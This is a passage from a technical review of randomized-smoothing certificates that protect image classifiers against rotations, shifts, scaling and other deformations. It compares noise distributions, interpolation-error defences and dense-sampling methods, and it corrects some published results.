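With 100,000 samples, the Gaussian radius also cannot exceed about 3.8σ. For shifts on CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.1, or 1.6 pixels, the limit is 6.1 pixels. Certified accuracy was 73% at a radius of 6 pixels and zero at 8.

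Li and colleagues compare several distributions scaled to the same variance. Their formulas give the following radii for variance 1 and pB = 1 − pA:

| Noise | pA = 0.6 | pA = 0.9 | pA = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.35 | 1.39 | 1.70 |
| Gaussian | 0.25 | 1.28 | 2.33 |
| Laplace | 0.16 | 1.14 | 2.77 |
| Exponential (parameters ≥ 0 only) | 0.22 | 1.61 | 3.91 |

Uniform noise gives the strongest guarantee when the vote is close and the weakest when it is nearly unanimous. This comparison assumes that the network has the same pA under each kind of noise. A real network may not, for example because Laplace noise produces extreme deformations more often than Gaussian noise of the same variance.

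### One-sided and multiplicative parameters

Some parameters cannot be negative. The standard example is the strength of a Gaussian blur. Blur does not move pixels, but the mathematics is the same for any one-sided parameter. Li and colleagues use exponential noise for it. If the noise has mean m, they prove that the label stays constant for every α between 0 and

−m · ln(1 − pA + pB).

Raising the parameter by α removes all draws below α, which make up a share 1 − e^(−α/m) of the total. The remaining draws all gain weight by the same factor. In the worst case, every removed draw was a vote for the leading class, so that class stays ahead as long as pA − (1 − e^(−α/m)) > pB. With pA = 0.95 and pB = 0.05, the radius is 2.3 times the mean.

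Scaling factors raise a different problem, because scaling twice multiplies the factors, and a factor of 1 leaves the image unchanged. Alfarra and colleagues treat α − 1 as an ordinary parameter with uniform noise. One can also put Gaussian noise on the logarithm of the factor. With that noise, the radius of 0.33 in the example with σ = 0.2 covers factors from e^(−0.33) to e^(0.33), or 0.72 to 1.39.

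Muravev and Petiushko (2021), in *Certified Robustness via Randomized Smoothing over Multiplicative Parameters of Input Transformations*, work with the factor directly. Exponential noise does not suit them because it is densest at 0, far from the neutral factor 1. They use the Rayleigh distribution, which also takes only positive values but peaks away from zero, and set its median to 1. With pB = 1 − pA, the certified factors lie between

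γ₁ = √(ln pA / ln ½) and γ₂ = √(ln(1 − pA) / ln ½).

The bounds γ₁ and γ₂ are quantiles of the noise, with a share 1 − pA of the draws falling below γ₁ and a share pA below γ₂. For an enlargement, the worst network assigns the leading label to every draw up to γ₂ and to no others. Multiplying every draw by γ₂ moves the median from 1 to γ₂, so half the draws get the leading label and the vote is tied.

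At pA = 0.9, the certificate covers factors from 0.39 to 1.82. This range is wide because the noise has a wide spread, which is determined by fixing the median at 1. One draw in ten falls below 0.39 and one in ten above 1.82, and the network has to classify most of these extreme versions of the image correctly to reach a high pA.

Muravev and Petiushko tested their method on gamma correction, which raises each brightness value to a power. On CIFAR-10, the method certified more images at small powers with Rayleigh noise than with uniform, Gaussian or Laplace noise, but Rayleigh noise was not best in every case.

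### Radii by simulation

For many combinations of noise and transformation, nobody has derived a closed formula. The General Lipschitz method of Korzh and colleagues computes the bound by simulation. It draws many random parameters and computes how strongly the probability density at each draw responds to a small shift in the centre. If the leading class has average h, the most fragile network assigns that class to exactly the fraction h of draws with the strongest response. This worst case limits how fast the average can change at that point, and adding up the limits along a path shows how far the centre can move before the average could drop to one half. For Gaussian noise and parameters that add, the calculation gives the usual formula.

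The simulation has to run only once for each transformation and took 170 seconds for contrast combined with brightness. After that, each image needs only an estimate of h, for which Korzh and colleagues drew 1,000 samples. On ImageNet, they certified 49% of images against shifts of up to 56 pixels, compared with 28% for the method of Li and colleagues. They also certified 20% of images against a combination of shifts of up to 3 pixels, blur, and slight changes in brightness and contrast.

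The method applies only to resolvable transformations, for which applying the transformation twice equals applying it once with some other parameter. Ordinary rotation and scaling do not qualify because they require interpolation. The stated failure probability of 0.001 covers only the estimate of h, not the simulated bound. Korzh and colleagues show that the simulated curves barely change once the sample is large, which is reassuring but does not prove the bound.

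### Discarding unwanted draws

One could also draw the parameters from a Gaussian and discard any outside an allowed range. Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026), in *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets*, prove that the usual radius remains valid if the allowed set is fixed and convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. An interval of angles meets these conditions, and so does the set of all positive scaling factors.

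The allowed set must stay fixed when the centre moves. Suppose the noise extends only 2σ on either side of the centre, and the network gives the leading label only to parameters within 2σ of zero. When the centre is at zero, every draw receives that label, and the formula gives a radius of about 3.8σ. But after the centre moves by 2σ, which is within that radius, half of the draws receive another label.

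The formula can also overstate the radius when the filter keeps a set that is not convex. In one example from Khilji and colleagues, the parameter is a single number, σ is 1, and the filter keeps only draws below −1 or above 1. The network gives one label to the lower group and another to the upper group. With the centre at −0.1, the lower group's label gets 57.6% of the surviving draws, and the formula gives a radius of 0.19. But the smoothed label changes at zero, which is only 0.1 away.

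It is easy to make this mistake with affine noise, because even a sensible-looking filter can allow a set of maps that is not convex. One such filter drops every map that flattens or mirrors the image. The identity and a half turn both pass, but the map halfway between them collapses the whole image to the colour of its centre. Khilji and colleagues correct the mistake by dividing the votes by the total number of draws, including discarded ones. In the one-dimensional example, this gives the exact radius of 0.1. A separate upper bound on pB is then needed, because pA may well be below one half.

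### Results by deformation class

Alfarra and colleagues trained networks at several noise levels for each class. The table gives the highest certified accuracy any of these networks reached at each radius. Affine and cosine radii are in the coordinates from −1 to 1, and vector-field radii are in pixels.

| Class | Radius | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affine | 0.1 | 99.1% | 90.5% | 36.6% |
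| Affine | 0.2 | 98.5% | 85.5% | 21.2% |
| Affine | 0.5 | 80.4% | 50.8% | not tested |
| Cosine, k = 2 | 0.1 | 97.6% | 83.2% | not tested |
| Cosine, k = 2 | 0.2 | 91.7% | 69.5% | not tested |
| Cosine, k = 2 | 0.5 | 22.5% | 44.1% | not tested |
| Free vector field | 2 | 90.2% | 69.5% | not tested |
| Free vector field | 5 | 31.0% | 51.1% | not tested |
| Free vector field | 10 | 5.2% | 42.4% | not tested |

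A deployed classifier has to use one noise level, so it will not get the best figure in every row. For cosine warps on CIFAR-10, the network with σ = 0.1 reached 83.2% at radius 0.1 but could certify nothing at 0.4. The network with σ = 0.5 certified 50.2% at 0.4, but only 66.8% at 0.1.

The affine networks also cover composite deformations, since one only has to look up the required radius. For a shear of up to 0.02 with a rotation of up to 2 degrees, the certified accuracy was 91.3% on CIFAR-10 and 43.6% on ImageNet. For a 10-degree rotation combined with 20% scaling and a shift of 4 to 5 pixels, it was 79.8% on MNIST and 50.4% on CIFAR-10.

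On ImageNet, accuracy is low even at small radii. The affine networks certify at most 49% of images at a radius of 0.02, which allows a rotation of less than one degree. For shifts, accuracy was only about 52% even at radius zero. Alfarra and colleagues attribute this to suboptimal training, which probably explains the affine results too.

The vector-field results on CIFAR-10 are surprisingly good at high noise. With σ = 0.9, each pixel takes its value from a random place typically more than 14 pixels away, on an image 32 pixels wide. This destroys nearly all shapes, yet the certified accuracy at a radius of 1 pixel was 50.7%, compared with 11.5% on MNIST. Alfarra and colleagues suspect that colour helps to tell the CIFAR-10 classes apart. If so, these certificates are large partly because training has made the network insensitive to where things are in the picture.

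Two published results need correcting. The main text gives 80% for cosine warps on CIFAR-10 at radius 0.2, but the detailed results peak at 69.5%. The ImageNet rotation results for λ = 90 degrees include certificates of up to 180 degrees, which the theorem rules out, so that row is probably mislabelled. The headline 39% for ImageNet rotations within 10 degrees matches the network with λ = 108 degrees, so it is not affected.

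### Noise shaped by neighbouring images

Niazi and colleagues use an image's nearest neighbours to shape Gaussian noise, which they add to a vector that represents the image. They do not average over deformations. The vector contains pixel values for face photographs and, for ImageNet, the strengths of concepts that another network has detected in the picture.

Their certificate covers an ellipsoid around the clean image. Along each main direction in which the neighbours vary, it extends their standard deviation in that direction multiplied by σΦ⁻¹(pA). They drew only 100 samples per certificate, which limits the multiplier to about 1.5σ. At σ = 0.5, the certificate therefore reaches at most about three quarters of a standard deviation in each direction.

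| σ | Faces, equal noise | Faces, shaped noise | Concepts, equal noise | Concepts, shaped noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 93% | 92% | 67.1% | 68.1% |
| 0.1 | 72% | 92% | 45.8% | 68.6% |
| 0.5 | 45% | 92% | 0% | 63.8% |
| 1.0 | 45% | 86% | 0% | 47.2% |

The face task was to detect a smile. Under strong equal noise, the network predicted "no smile" for every picture, so the 45% is the share of test faces without one. Much of the gap comes from the amount of noise. In one ImageNet example at σ = 1, shaped noise moved the concept vector by a distance of 5, and equal noise by 90. Niazi and colleagues also ran comparisons with matched noise sizes, which suggest that restricting the noise to the neighbours' directions is an important part of the gain.

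The proof keeps the shape of the noise fixed while the image moves within the ellipsoid. In practice, a changed image would have different neighbours and therefore a different noise shape, so the proof does not cover the resulting classifier.

### What moves in the proof

The guarantee of Alfarra and colleagues has a similar restriction. Corollary 1 compares g̃(x; 0) with g̃(x; ξ), and both average over deformed copies of the same clean image x. It therefore proves only that the label stays constant as the centre of the sampling distribution moves while x stays fixed. In the example with λ = 30 degrees, a certificate of 27 degrees means that averaging over angles from −30 to 30 gives the same label as averaging over angles from −3 to 57, or over any window in between.

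When λ = 180 degrees, the window contains every angle once, wherever its centre is, so the average does not depend on the centre. Even an untrained network therefore gives a constant answer over all angles once its outputs are averaged, which shows how little this kind of guarantee can require of a network. The general formula does not account for this, because it is written as if 190 degrees and −170 degrees were different rotations. On MNIST with λ = 180 degrees, the formula certified 87.5% of images at 150 degrees and none at 180, although all of the 94.6% that the classifier labelled correctly keep their label at every angle.

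Alfarra and colleagues concede that their approach is "a more relaxed version of certification" than a proof about predictions on deformed inputs. They consider it useful when an attacker controls the parameters of a simulator or an image generator. A deployed classifier usually has only the image it receives, and the guarantee applies to that image only if the deformation meets further conditions.

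## When the classifier sees only the deformed image

A deployed classifier receives one image and usually cannot tell whether someone has changed it. With pixel norms, a certificate for the received image can also cover the clean one. Suppose an attacker adds δ to a clean image x, and the classifier has a certificate of radius r around the received image x′ = x + δ. The distance from x′ to x equals the distance from x to x′, so the certificate covers x whenever ‖δ‖ is below r. If the certified radius is 0.64 and the attacker can change the image by at most 0.5, both images get the same label. Cullen and colleagues stress that this inference depends on knowing the attacker's limit.

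Deformations lack this symmetry, as Fischer and colleagues explain in *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing*. A parameter certificate around x′ covers the images φ(x′, β) for all β in some range, and the clean image may not be among them. For example, one row across the white stroke has the values 0, 0, 1, 0, 0. Shifting it half a pixel to the right with bilinear interpolation gives 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5, 0, and shifting it back gives 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.25, 0. Over the whole stroke, the result has an L2 distance of 2.7 from the original.

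No other shift recovers the clean image either. Bilinear interpolation averages pixels, and an average of values no greater than 0.5 cannot reach 1. The clean image is therefore outside the certified set, however large the certified radius around the received image.

### Two averages that can disagree

A smoothed classifier averages the base classifier's outputs over randomly deformed copies of an image. Let φ(x, α) be the clean image x deformed by the attacker's parameter α, and let ε be the random noise. The theorem of Alfarra and colleagues applies to the average over φ(x, α + ε), where each copy is made from the clean image in one step. The deployed classifier receives only φ(x, α) and must deform that image again, so it averages over φ(φ(x, α), ε).

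These two averages can give opposite answers. Suppose the base classifier labels an image "1" if any pixel is brighter than 0.6 and "blank" otherwise. The smoothing uses horizontal shifts drawn uniformly between −2 and 2 pixels. If the fractional part of a shift is f, the brightest pixel of the shifted clean stroke has value f or 1 − f, whichever is larger. This value exceeds 0.6 for 80% of the shifts, wherever the four-pixel range of shifts is centred. With pA = 0.8 and pB = 0.2, the certified radius is 2 · (0.8 − 0.2) = 1.2 pixels.

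Suppose the attacker shifts the stroke by half a pixel, well within this radius. The brightest pixel of the received image is 0.5, and it stays at 0.5 under every further shift. All random copies get the label "blank", so the deployed classifier is wrong. Because the vote is unanimous, the formula gives the wrong label a radius of almost 2 pixels, larger than the radius for the clean image.

The theorem is correct for the first average, but the deployed classifier computes the second. The two are identical if applying two deformations in succession adds their parameters and resampling loses no information.

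### When parameters add

Li and colleagues call a deformation resolvable if, for any two parameters α and β, there is a parameter c(α, β) such that

φ(φ(x, α), β) = φ(x, c(α, β)) for every image x.

They also require c to be smooth and one-to-one in β. If a deformation is additive, meaning c(α, β) = α + β, the deployed average runs over φ(x, α + ε), as in the theorem, and the usual radius holds for received images. If a deformation is resolvable but not additive, the deployed classifier still averages over single deformations of the clean image, but the noise is now c(α, ε). Its distribution may not be a shifted copy of the original noise, in which case the radius needs a new derivation.

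The meaning of "composable" varies between papers. Fischer and colleagues use it for what Li and colleagues call additive, while Chu, Li and Li (2022), in *TPC*, use it for what Li and colleagues call resolvable.

Whether a deformation is additive can depend on which parameter describes it. Blurring with a Gaussian kernel of radius 3 and then with one of radius 4 equals blurring once with radius 5. Because the squares of the radii add (9 + 16 = 25), Li and colleagues use the squared radius as the parameter. *GSmooth* (2022), a later smoothing framework, treats blur and image translation as the basic cases to which the standard certified radius from Gaussian smoothing applies.

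Chu and colleagues work with point clouds, which are lists of positions in space such as a laser scanner produces. Moving the points requires no pixel grid and no interpolation, so only the parameters matter:

- Rotations about one fixed axis are additive, and the Gaussian radius applies to them without any correction.
- General rotations in space are resolvable but not additive. Turning an object by 10 degrees about one axis and then by 10 degrees about another is a single rotation, but one cannot find it by adding the parameters.
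- Tapering is not even resolvable. It multiplies a point's horizontal coordinates by 1 + θz, where z is the point's height. Doing this twice produces a term in z², which no single tapering contains.

Scaling factors multiply rather than add, so scaling by 1.2 twice gives 1.44 instead of 1.4. Suppose the factor has uniform noise with λ = 0.3 and the attacker scales by 1.2. In the theorem, the window of factors moves from 0.7–1.3 to 0.9–1.5, but the deployed classifier covers 1.2 times the original window, which is 0.84–1.56. This mismatch happens to be harmless because the worst case depends only on the total width of the strip that drops out and the strip that comes in. These widths are 0.14 and 0.26, which sum to 0.4, the same as in the additive case. Using the logarithm of the factor as the parameter makes scaling additive and removes the mismatch.

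Affine maps are less forgiving. Leaving shifts aside, an affine map takes the value at position p from (I + A)p, where the matrix A holds the coefficients a, b, c and d. If the attacker applies A and the smoothing then applies a random E, the pixel values come from

(I + A)(I + E)p = (I + A + E + AE)p.

Because of the extra term AE, the coefficients do not add, even for an ideal image without pixels. The noise around the attacked position is (I + A)E instead of E, and the random shifts change in the same way. If I + A is a rotation, the distribution of the Gaussian noise stays the same. The affine radius therefore still holds for rotations, shifts and combinations of the two.

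The guarantee does not hold under scaling. With σ = 0.2 and pA = 0.921, the formula gives a radius of 0.283, equal to the affine norm of a scaling by 1.2. The scaling also makes all six noise components 1.2 times larger, so a base classifier that fails mainly on large deformations fails more often than the proof allows for. In the worst case with two labels, the correct label gets only about 46% of the vote on the received image.

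### What resampling loses

Rotation with bilinear interpolation is not additive, although it would be if images had no pixels, since angles in the plane add up. Li and colleagues show that turning a photograph by 15 degrees twice gives a slightly different picture from turning it by 30 degrees once, because turning it twice averages the pixels twice.

A shift also pushes content past the border of the image, even when it is by a whole pixel and needs no interpolation. The table shows this for a row of four pixels with the values a, b, c and d, shifted one pixel to the right and then back.

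| Padding | Shifted right | Shifted back |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 0 a b c | a b c 0 |
| Mirrored | a a b c | a b c c |
| Wrap-around | d a b c | a b c d |

The table shows that translation is not additive with a mirrored or a black border, because both rules lose d. Only wrap-around restores the row. Li and colleagues say the same about the black border but state that translation is additive with a mirrored one. Strictly speaking, their translation proof therefore does not carry over to received images with mirrored borders. The damage is limited to a strip as wide as the shift, which is minor for a shift of one or two pixels. At 56 pixels, the largest ImageNet shift that Korzh and colleagues certify, the strip is a quarter of the image wide.

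Li and colleagues mention that whole-pixel shifts with black borders can instead be checked by running the classifier on every shift, since there are only finitely many. This check is exact, but it has to start from the clean image.

### Ignoring the interpolation error

Fischer and colleagues distinguish two guarantees that a defence can offer. A distributional guarantee is computed in advance on a test set and holds on average for images from the same source. If 70% of the test images have a certificate, about 70% of other images from that source would have one too, but the test does not show which ones. An individual guarantee applies to the image that the classifier has just received.

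The simplest of the three proposed defences is BaseSPT, where SPT refers to smoothing over the parameters of a transformation. It takes a vote over random deformations of the received image and treats the deformation as if it were additive. It works with an existing network without retraining.

BaseSPT works well as a heuristic. To attack an image, Fischer and colleagues drew 100 random parameters and kept the one with the highest loss. With rotations of up to 30 degrees, BaseSPT raised accuracy on the attacked images from 26% to 85% on CIFAR-10 and from 56% to 76% on ImageNet. With shifts of up to 4 pixels on MNIST, it raised accuracy from 3% to 53%. They tested the undefended and the smoothed classifier on the same attacked images, so an attack aimed at the smoothed classifier might lower its accuracy further.

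One can also use the BaseSPT vote in the radius formula, although the theorem's condition does not hold. To check how often the resulting radius is wrong, Fischer and colleagues computed it for 30 images from each dataset, drew random deformations within it and checked whether the label changed.

| Dataset | Median radius, rotation | Images with a violation | Median radius, shift | Images with a violation |
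|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 28.3° | 0 | 1.1 pixels | 0 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 13.5° | 1 | 1.8 pixels | 1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 19.2° | 14 | 4.8 pixels | 14 |
| German traffic signs | 20.9° | 0 | 2.6 pixels | 0 |
| ImageNet | 27.1° | 1 | 16.4 pixels | 0 |

On CIFAR-10, the supposed guarantee failed for nearly half of the images. Random draws can miss a violation, so the true number of failures may be higher.

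In a follow-up test on rotations, Fischer and colleagues retrained the networks with a vignette, a mask that blackens everything outside a central circle, so that rotation no longer moves visible content out of the frame. Ten of the 30 CIFAR-10 images still had violations. When they replaced the two successive rotations with a single rotation of the clean image by the summed angle, every violation disappeared, which shows that rotating the image twice had caused them. This result matches the theorem, but a deployed classifier would need the clean image and the attacker's angle to make the same replacement.

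### A margin for the error

DistSPT, the second defence, allows for the interpolation error. Let E be an upper bound on the L2 distance between an image deformed twice and the same image deformed once by the sum of the two parameters. DistSPT needs a classifier whose prediction cannot change when the pixels change by an L2 distance of E or less. Such a classifier predicts the same class for both versions, so its predictions are the same as if rotation were additive.

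Fischer and colleagues build this classifier with ordinary pixel-noise smoothing and place it inside the vote over angles:

1. Rotate the received image by a random angle.
2. Add pixel noise to many copies of the result and take a vote.
3. Keep the winning label if its certified pixel radius is at least E, and otherwise count the angle as an error.
4. Repeat this for many angles and compute the certified angle from the second vote.

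The bound E may not hold for a few random angles, and the inner certificate may be wrong with a small probability. To account for both errors, one subtracts the sum of their probabilities from pA and adds it to pB before using the radius formula. In the rotation experiments, this correction was 0.003.

Fischer and colleagues estimated E from data. For MNIST and CIFAR-10, they took 1,000 training images, drew random smoothing angles, and bounded the error over all attack angles with interval arithmetic, which carries a lower and an upper limit through each step of a calculation. They then set E to about 1.5 times the largest error they had found. A further check on 1,000 images showed, with 99.9% confidence, that the bound holds for at least 99% of images. The guarantee is therefore distributional, since the bound could fail for the received image.

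To keep E small, they apply the vignette and then a Gaussian blur, which removes much of the fine detail where interpolation errors concentrate. The table gives the largest rotation error they observed with and without these steps.

| Dataset | Vignette and blur | Blur only | Vignette only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.36 | 0.36 | 2.47 | 2.51 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.51 | 6.08 | 2.66 | 18.17 |
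| ImageNet | 0.91 | 70.66 | 9.25 | 75.69 |

Without preprocessing, these errors would exceed any pixel radius that smoothing can certify. The vignette has little effect on MNIST images because their corners are already black.

Even the reduced error E was 0.77 on CIFAR-10. The pixel noise had a standard deviation of 0.25, so the inner radius had to reach 3.1 standard deviations, which requires the network to give the same label to at least 99.9% of the noisy copies at each angle. With 200 angles and 10,000 noisy copies per angle, each image also takes two million network evaluations.

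The results below assume that an attacker can rotate the image by up to 30 degrees in either direction. Restricted ImageNet is a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

| Dataset | Accuracy, base network | Accuracy, DistSPT | Lower quartile of radius | Median radius | Upper quartile of radius | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99% | 97% | 38.2° | 44.9° | 54.1° | 3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 72% | 56% | 6.8° | 25.4° | 30° (clipped) | 96 |
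| Restricted ImageNet | 84% | 73% | 12.2° | 30° (clipped) | 30° (clipped) | 86 |
| ImageNet | 32% | 23% | 1.9° | 16.2° | 26.3° | 86 |

Fischer and colleagues clip radii at 30 degrees because they computed E only for attacks within that range. The formula may give a radius of 40 degrees, but they have no bound on the interpolation error of a 40-degree attack. On MNIST, radii can exceed 30 degrees because the same E also held for rotations of up to 180 degrees. In a separate MNIST test over that range, the method certified 84% of images, with a median radius of 180 degrees.

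The paper's headline figure is 73% "for rotations with up to ±30°" on Restricted ImageNet. The quartiles show that many of these images have a certified radius below 30°. If the quartiles refer to the correctly classified images, as Alfarra and colleagues read them, between 37% and 55% of all test images are certified for the full 30°. On the full ImageNet, the share is below 6%.

For both ImageNet results, bounding the error over all attack angles required too much computation because the images are so large, so Fischer and colleagues took the maximum over ten random angles instead. The proof therefore covers only an attacker who picks the angle at random, not one who searches for the angle with the largest interpolation error. However, Fischer and colleagues report that the two ways of computing the maximum give similar values.

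DistSPT also handled shifts of up to 2 pixels along each axis on MNIST, with 95% accuracy. The lower quartile of the certified radius was 2.41 pixels, short of the 2.83 pixels needed to reach a corner of the square of allowed shifts. The median radius was large enough to cover the whole square.

A larger E can reduce the method's accuracy to zero. Bicubic interpolation roughly doubles the largest error on ImageNet, from 0.91 to 1.84. Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet was 68% with E set to exactly 1.84, but fell to zero when the usual safety factor of 1.5 raised E to 2.76.

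### Every clean image that could lie behind the received one

IndivSPT, the third defence, replaces the data-based bound with one computed for the received image x′. The classifier receives neither the clean image x nor the attacker's parameter, but the defence assumes a range for the parameter. Fischer and colleagues therefore compute a set that contains every clean image that could have produced x′ under some parameter in that range, then bound the interpolation error over the whole set.

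The set consists of an interval for each clean pixel. Every received pixel is a weighted average of up to four clean ones. Suppose a received pixel has the value 0.9 and one of its clean pixels has weight 0.7. The other three have a combined weight of 0.3, and since pixel values range from 0 to 1, together they contribute between 0 and 0.3. The first clean pixel must then lie between (0.9 − 0.3)/0.7 ≈ 0.86 and 0.9/0.7 ≈ 1.29. No pixel exceeds 1, so its interval is 0.86 to 1.

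The weights depend on the unknown angle, so the calculation must allow for every angle in the assumed range. Several received pixels constrain the same clean pixel, so the algorithm intersects the intervals they give for it. It then repeats the process, ten times in the experiments, with the narrower intervals in place of the 0-to-1 guesses. It also splits the range of angles into small pieces. If a piece leaves some pixel with no possible value, the true angle cannot lie in that piece, so the algorithm discards it.

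Once E holds for every candidate, the vote on the received image x′ equals a vote over rotations of the clean image, centred at the attacker's angle. If the certified radius is at least as large as the assumed range of angles, moving the centre back to zero does not change the label. The received image therefore provably has the same label as the clean image, even though the classifier has never seen the clean image. Like the pixel-norm argument, this one depends on an assumed limit on the attacker.

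On MNIST, Fischer and colleagues tested it with rotations of up to 10 degrees, making three attacked versions of each of 1,000 images. The smoothed classifier labelled 98% of them correctly and certified 76% of those, or about 74% of the total. This took 46 seconds per image, nearly all of it for the smoothing. With shifts of up to 1 pixel along each axis, on 100 images, it labelled 71% correctly and certified 88% of those, or about 62% of the total. A shift rules out fewer candidates than a rotation, and the time rose to 159 seconds per image. The blur is essential here too, since the certification rate falls to 11% without it.

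The method fails on ImageNet because the intervals for some pixels stay wide. The resulting bound E is around 40, whereas Fischer and colleagues consider 2 the most that smoothing can handle. They point out that a person can easily recognise the reconstructed picture, which suggests that a more precise calculation could find a much smaller bound.

### Certificates that start from the clean image

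Alfarra and colleagues consider attackers that control a simulator or the pose of a face, and do not claim to solve this problem. They include the results of Fischer and colleagues and of Li and colleagues for completeness, but call them "not directly comparable" because the threat model differs.

Their threat model suits a classifier that can query the simulator. If the attacker sets the viewing angle to α, the classifier can request fresh views at α + ε for many random ε. The simulator renders each view from the scene in one step, so the classifier computes exactly the average in the theorem. A robot that turned its camera slightly and took several pictures would be in much the same position. The half-pixel attack on the white stroke would then fail, because most of the fresh views would show the stroke bright enough.

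The guarantee is less well suited to offline testing. An engineer has the clean test images and can compute the radius for each of them. But if the finished product has to smooth over the images it receives, the average it computes differs from the one used in the test. The 39% that Alfarra and colleagues report for ImageNet rotations within 10 degrees is therefore not a lower bound on such a product's accuracy on rotated images without an additional argument about interpolation, such as the margin in DistSPT.

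Fischer and colleagues had earlier objected that a method is "practically not feasible" if evaluating its classifier requires the unperturbed image. They were writing about an early version of the work by Li and colleagues, but the objection applies more directly to Alfarra and colleagues, whose definition of the smoothed classifier includes the clean image. Their certificate therefore cannot serve as a defence for incoming photographs. Certificates computed from clean images can still be useful to a tester, who has those images and may only want to know how a classifier will behave.

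Niazi and colleagues use noise whose shape depends on the clean image's neighbours, which raises the same problem. They cite a 2022 result by Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann that input-dependent noise can make a certificate unsound unless the noise changes slowly from one input to the next.

In an offline test, the certified classifier must take the received image as its input. The rotation certificates of Li and colleagues meet this condition. Computing them requires the clean image, but the classifier only adds pixel noise to the image it receives, so the proof applies to the label that a rotated photograph will get.

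## Certifying a whole range of angles by sampling it densely

The rotated copies of a photograph trace a curve through pixel space as the angle grows. A pixel-norm certificate covers a ball around one point on that curve. If balls with the same label cover the whole curve, every rotated copy gets that label. Li and colleagues certify rotation and scaling this way.

Let xᵢ = φ(x, αᵢ) be the clean image x rotated by a sampled angle αᵢ, and suppose the classifier labels xᵢ "car" with certified L2 radius R. It then also assigns the label "car" to any other rotated copy φ(x, α) within L2 distance R of xᵢ, because the pixel certificate covers every image within that distance, regardless of how the image was produced.

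Turning the 20-pixel white stroke by a small angle θ, in radians, changes two pixels in each row in proportion to the row's distance from the centre, so the total L2 distance is about 36.5θ. A ball of radius 0.58 therefore covers only about 0.9 degrees of the curve either way. Covering the range from −30 to 30 degrees takes at least 33 balls, and using more adds only computing time. A single ball around the upright stroke would need a radius of about 5.4, far more than smoothing can certify at a usable noise level.

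### Comparing the radius with the gap

The test for one clean image has four steps:

1. Choose N evenly spaced angles, including both ends of the range, and rotate the image by each.
2. Compute a bound M on the sampling gap, which is the largest L2 distance from any rotated copy in the range to the nearest sampled copy.
3. Apply randomized smoothing with pixel noise at each sampled copy, and let R be the smallest of the N certified radii.
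4. Accept the range if every sampled copy gets the correct label and M is below R.

Suppose σ is 0.25 and the correct label's lowest probability at any sampled angle is 0.99. Then the smallest radius is R = 0.25 · 2.33 = 0.58. A gap of 0.3 passes, but a gap of 0.7 fails, although the classifier may well be right at every angle. Doubling the number of angles roughly halves the larger gap to 0.35, and the range then passes if the radii at the new angles are also large enough. For the white stroke, gaps of 0.7 and 0.3 correspond to angles 2.2 and 0.9 degrees apart.

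Sampling more angles shrinks the gap, so the pixel noise can be weak. Li and colleagues used σ = 0.12 on MNIST and 0.05 on CIFAR-10, which leaves a photograph easy to recognise. The base network must still classify rotated images correctly, so they trained it on noisy images rotated by random angles from a range slightly wider than the certified one.

All N radii have to be valid at once, so the procedure divides the allowed failure probability of 0.001 by N. It draws at most 10,000 noisy copies per angle. With 556 angles, the radius is at most 3.0σ, even if every copy gets the same label. At the CIFAR-10 noise level this is 0.15, and the gap has to be smaller than the radius.

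The procedure rarely needs all 10,000 copies, because it only has to show that each radius exceeds M. It draws copies in batches, moves to the next angle once the lower bound on the radius passes M, and abandons the image if any angle fails. On CIFAR-10, however, it can check the same vote about 40 times and stop at the first success, which raises the probability of a false success above the stated 0.001. Also dividing the failure probability by the number of checks would fix this, and would lower the ceiling only from 3.0σ to 2.9σ.

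### Bounding the gap between sampled angles

The gap is a maximum over infinitely many angles, so measuring it at finitely many is not enough. Let gᵢ(α) be the squared L2 distance between φ(x, α) and xᵢ. For an angle α between αᵢ and αᵢ₊₁, the squared distance to the nearer of xᵢ and xᵢ₊₁ is the smaller of gᵢ(α) and gᵢ₊₁(α).

Li and colleagues place n finer angles in each interval and evaluate both functions there. Suppose that neither function can change faster than L per radian, and let γ lie between two neighbouring fine angles γ₁ and γ₂ that are h apart. Then, for either function g,

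g(γ) ≤ g(γ₁) + L(γ − γ₁) and g(γ) ≤ g(γ₂) + L(γ₂ − γ).

Adding the two inequalities and dividing by 2 gives

g(γ) ≤ ½(g(γ₁) + g(γ₂)) + ½Lh.

For each pair of neighbouring fine angles, one computes this bound for both functions and keeps the smaller. The largest of these values over the whole range bounds the squared gap, and M here is its square root. The paper instead uses M for the squared bound, so it is easy to forget to take the root. If R = 0.58, a gap of 0.7 is too large, but its square is only 0.49, so comparing the square with R would wrongly accept the range.

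The constant L comes from how bilinear interpolation works. When the image turns, a pixel at distance d from the centre takes its value from a point that moves d pixels per radian. If the four pixels around that point differ in brightness by at most s, the interpolated value changes by at most √2 · d · s per radian. The squared difference between two values can change 2b times as fast, where b is the largest brightness along the point's path. Summing over all pixels and colour channels gives

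L = 2√2 · Σ d · s · b.

The published formula has 2 where it should have 2√2 for rotation, and its constant for scaling is half what the derivation gives. But the main text also adds Lh when ½Lh would be enough, and the excess makes up for both errors, so the main procedure is still sound. The version in the appendix adds only ½Lh, so it needs the larger constants.

This L is a very loose bound, so the fine angles are necessary. Suppose a CIFAR-10 photograph has s = 0.1 and b = 0.5 everywhere, and 556 angles spaced 0.108 degrees apart cover 60 degrees. Without finer angles, the term ½Lh would be 3.1, which means a gap of at least 1.8. With 200 fine angles in each interval, the term falls to 0.016 and raises a gap of 0.3 to only about 0.33.

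The fine angles add little computing time because the gap depends only on the image and can be computed without running the network. With N = 556 and n = 200, this means making about 111,000 rotated copies and comparing their pixels, which took less than 2 seconds per CIFAR-10 image with ten processes running in parallel. The network classifies noisy copies only at the 556 coarse angles, at most 5.6 million in total. If all 111,000 angles needed their own pixel certificate, the maximum would be about 1.1 billion. One can also compute the gaps for a test set once and reuse them for every network.

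Comparing the smallest radius with the largest gap is stricter than necessary. It would be enough for each interval's gap to be smaller than the radii at its two ends. An image that fails the stricter test could then still be certified if its smallest radius occurs at an angle where the picture changes slowly.

### Why the corners are black

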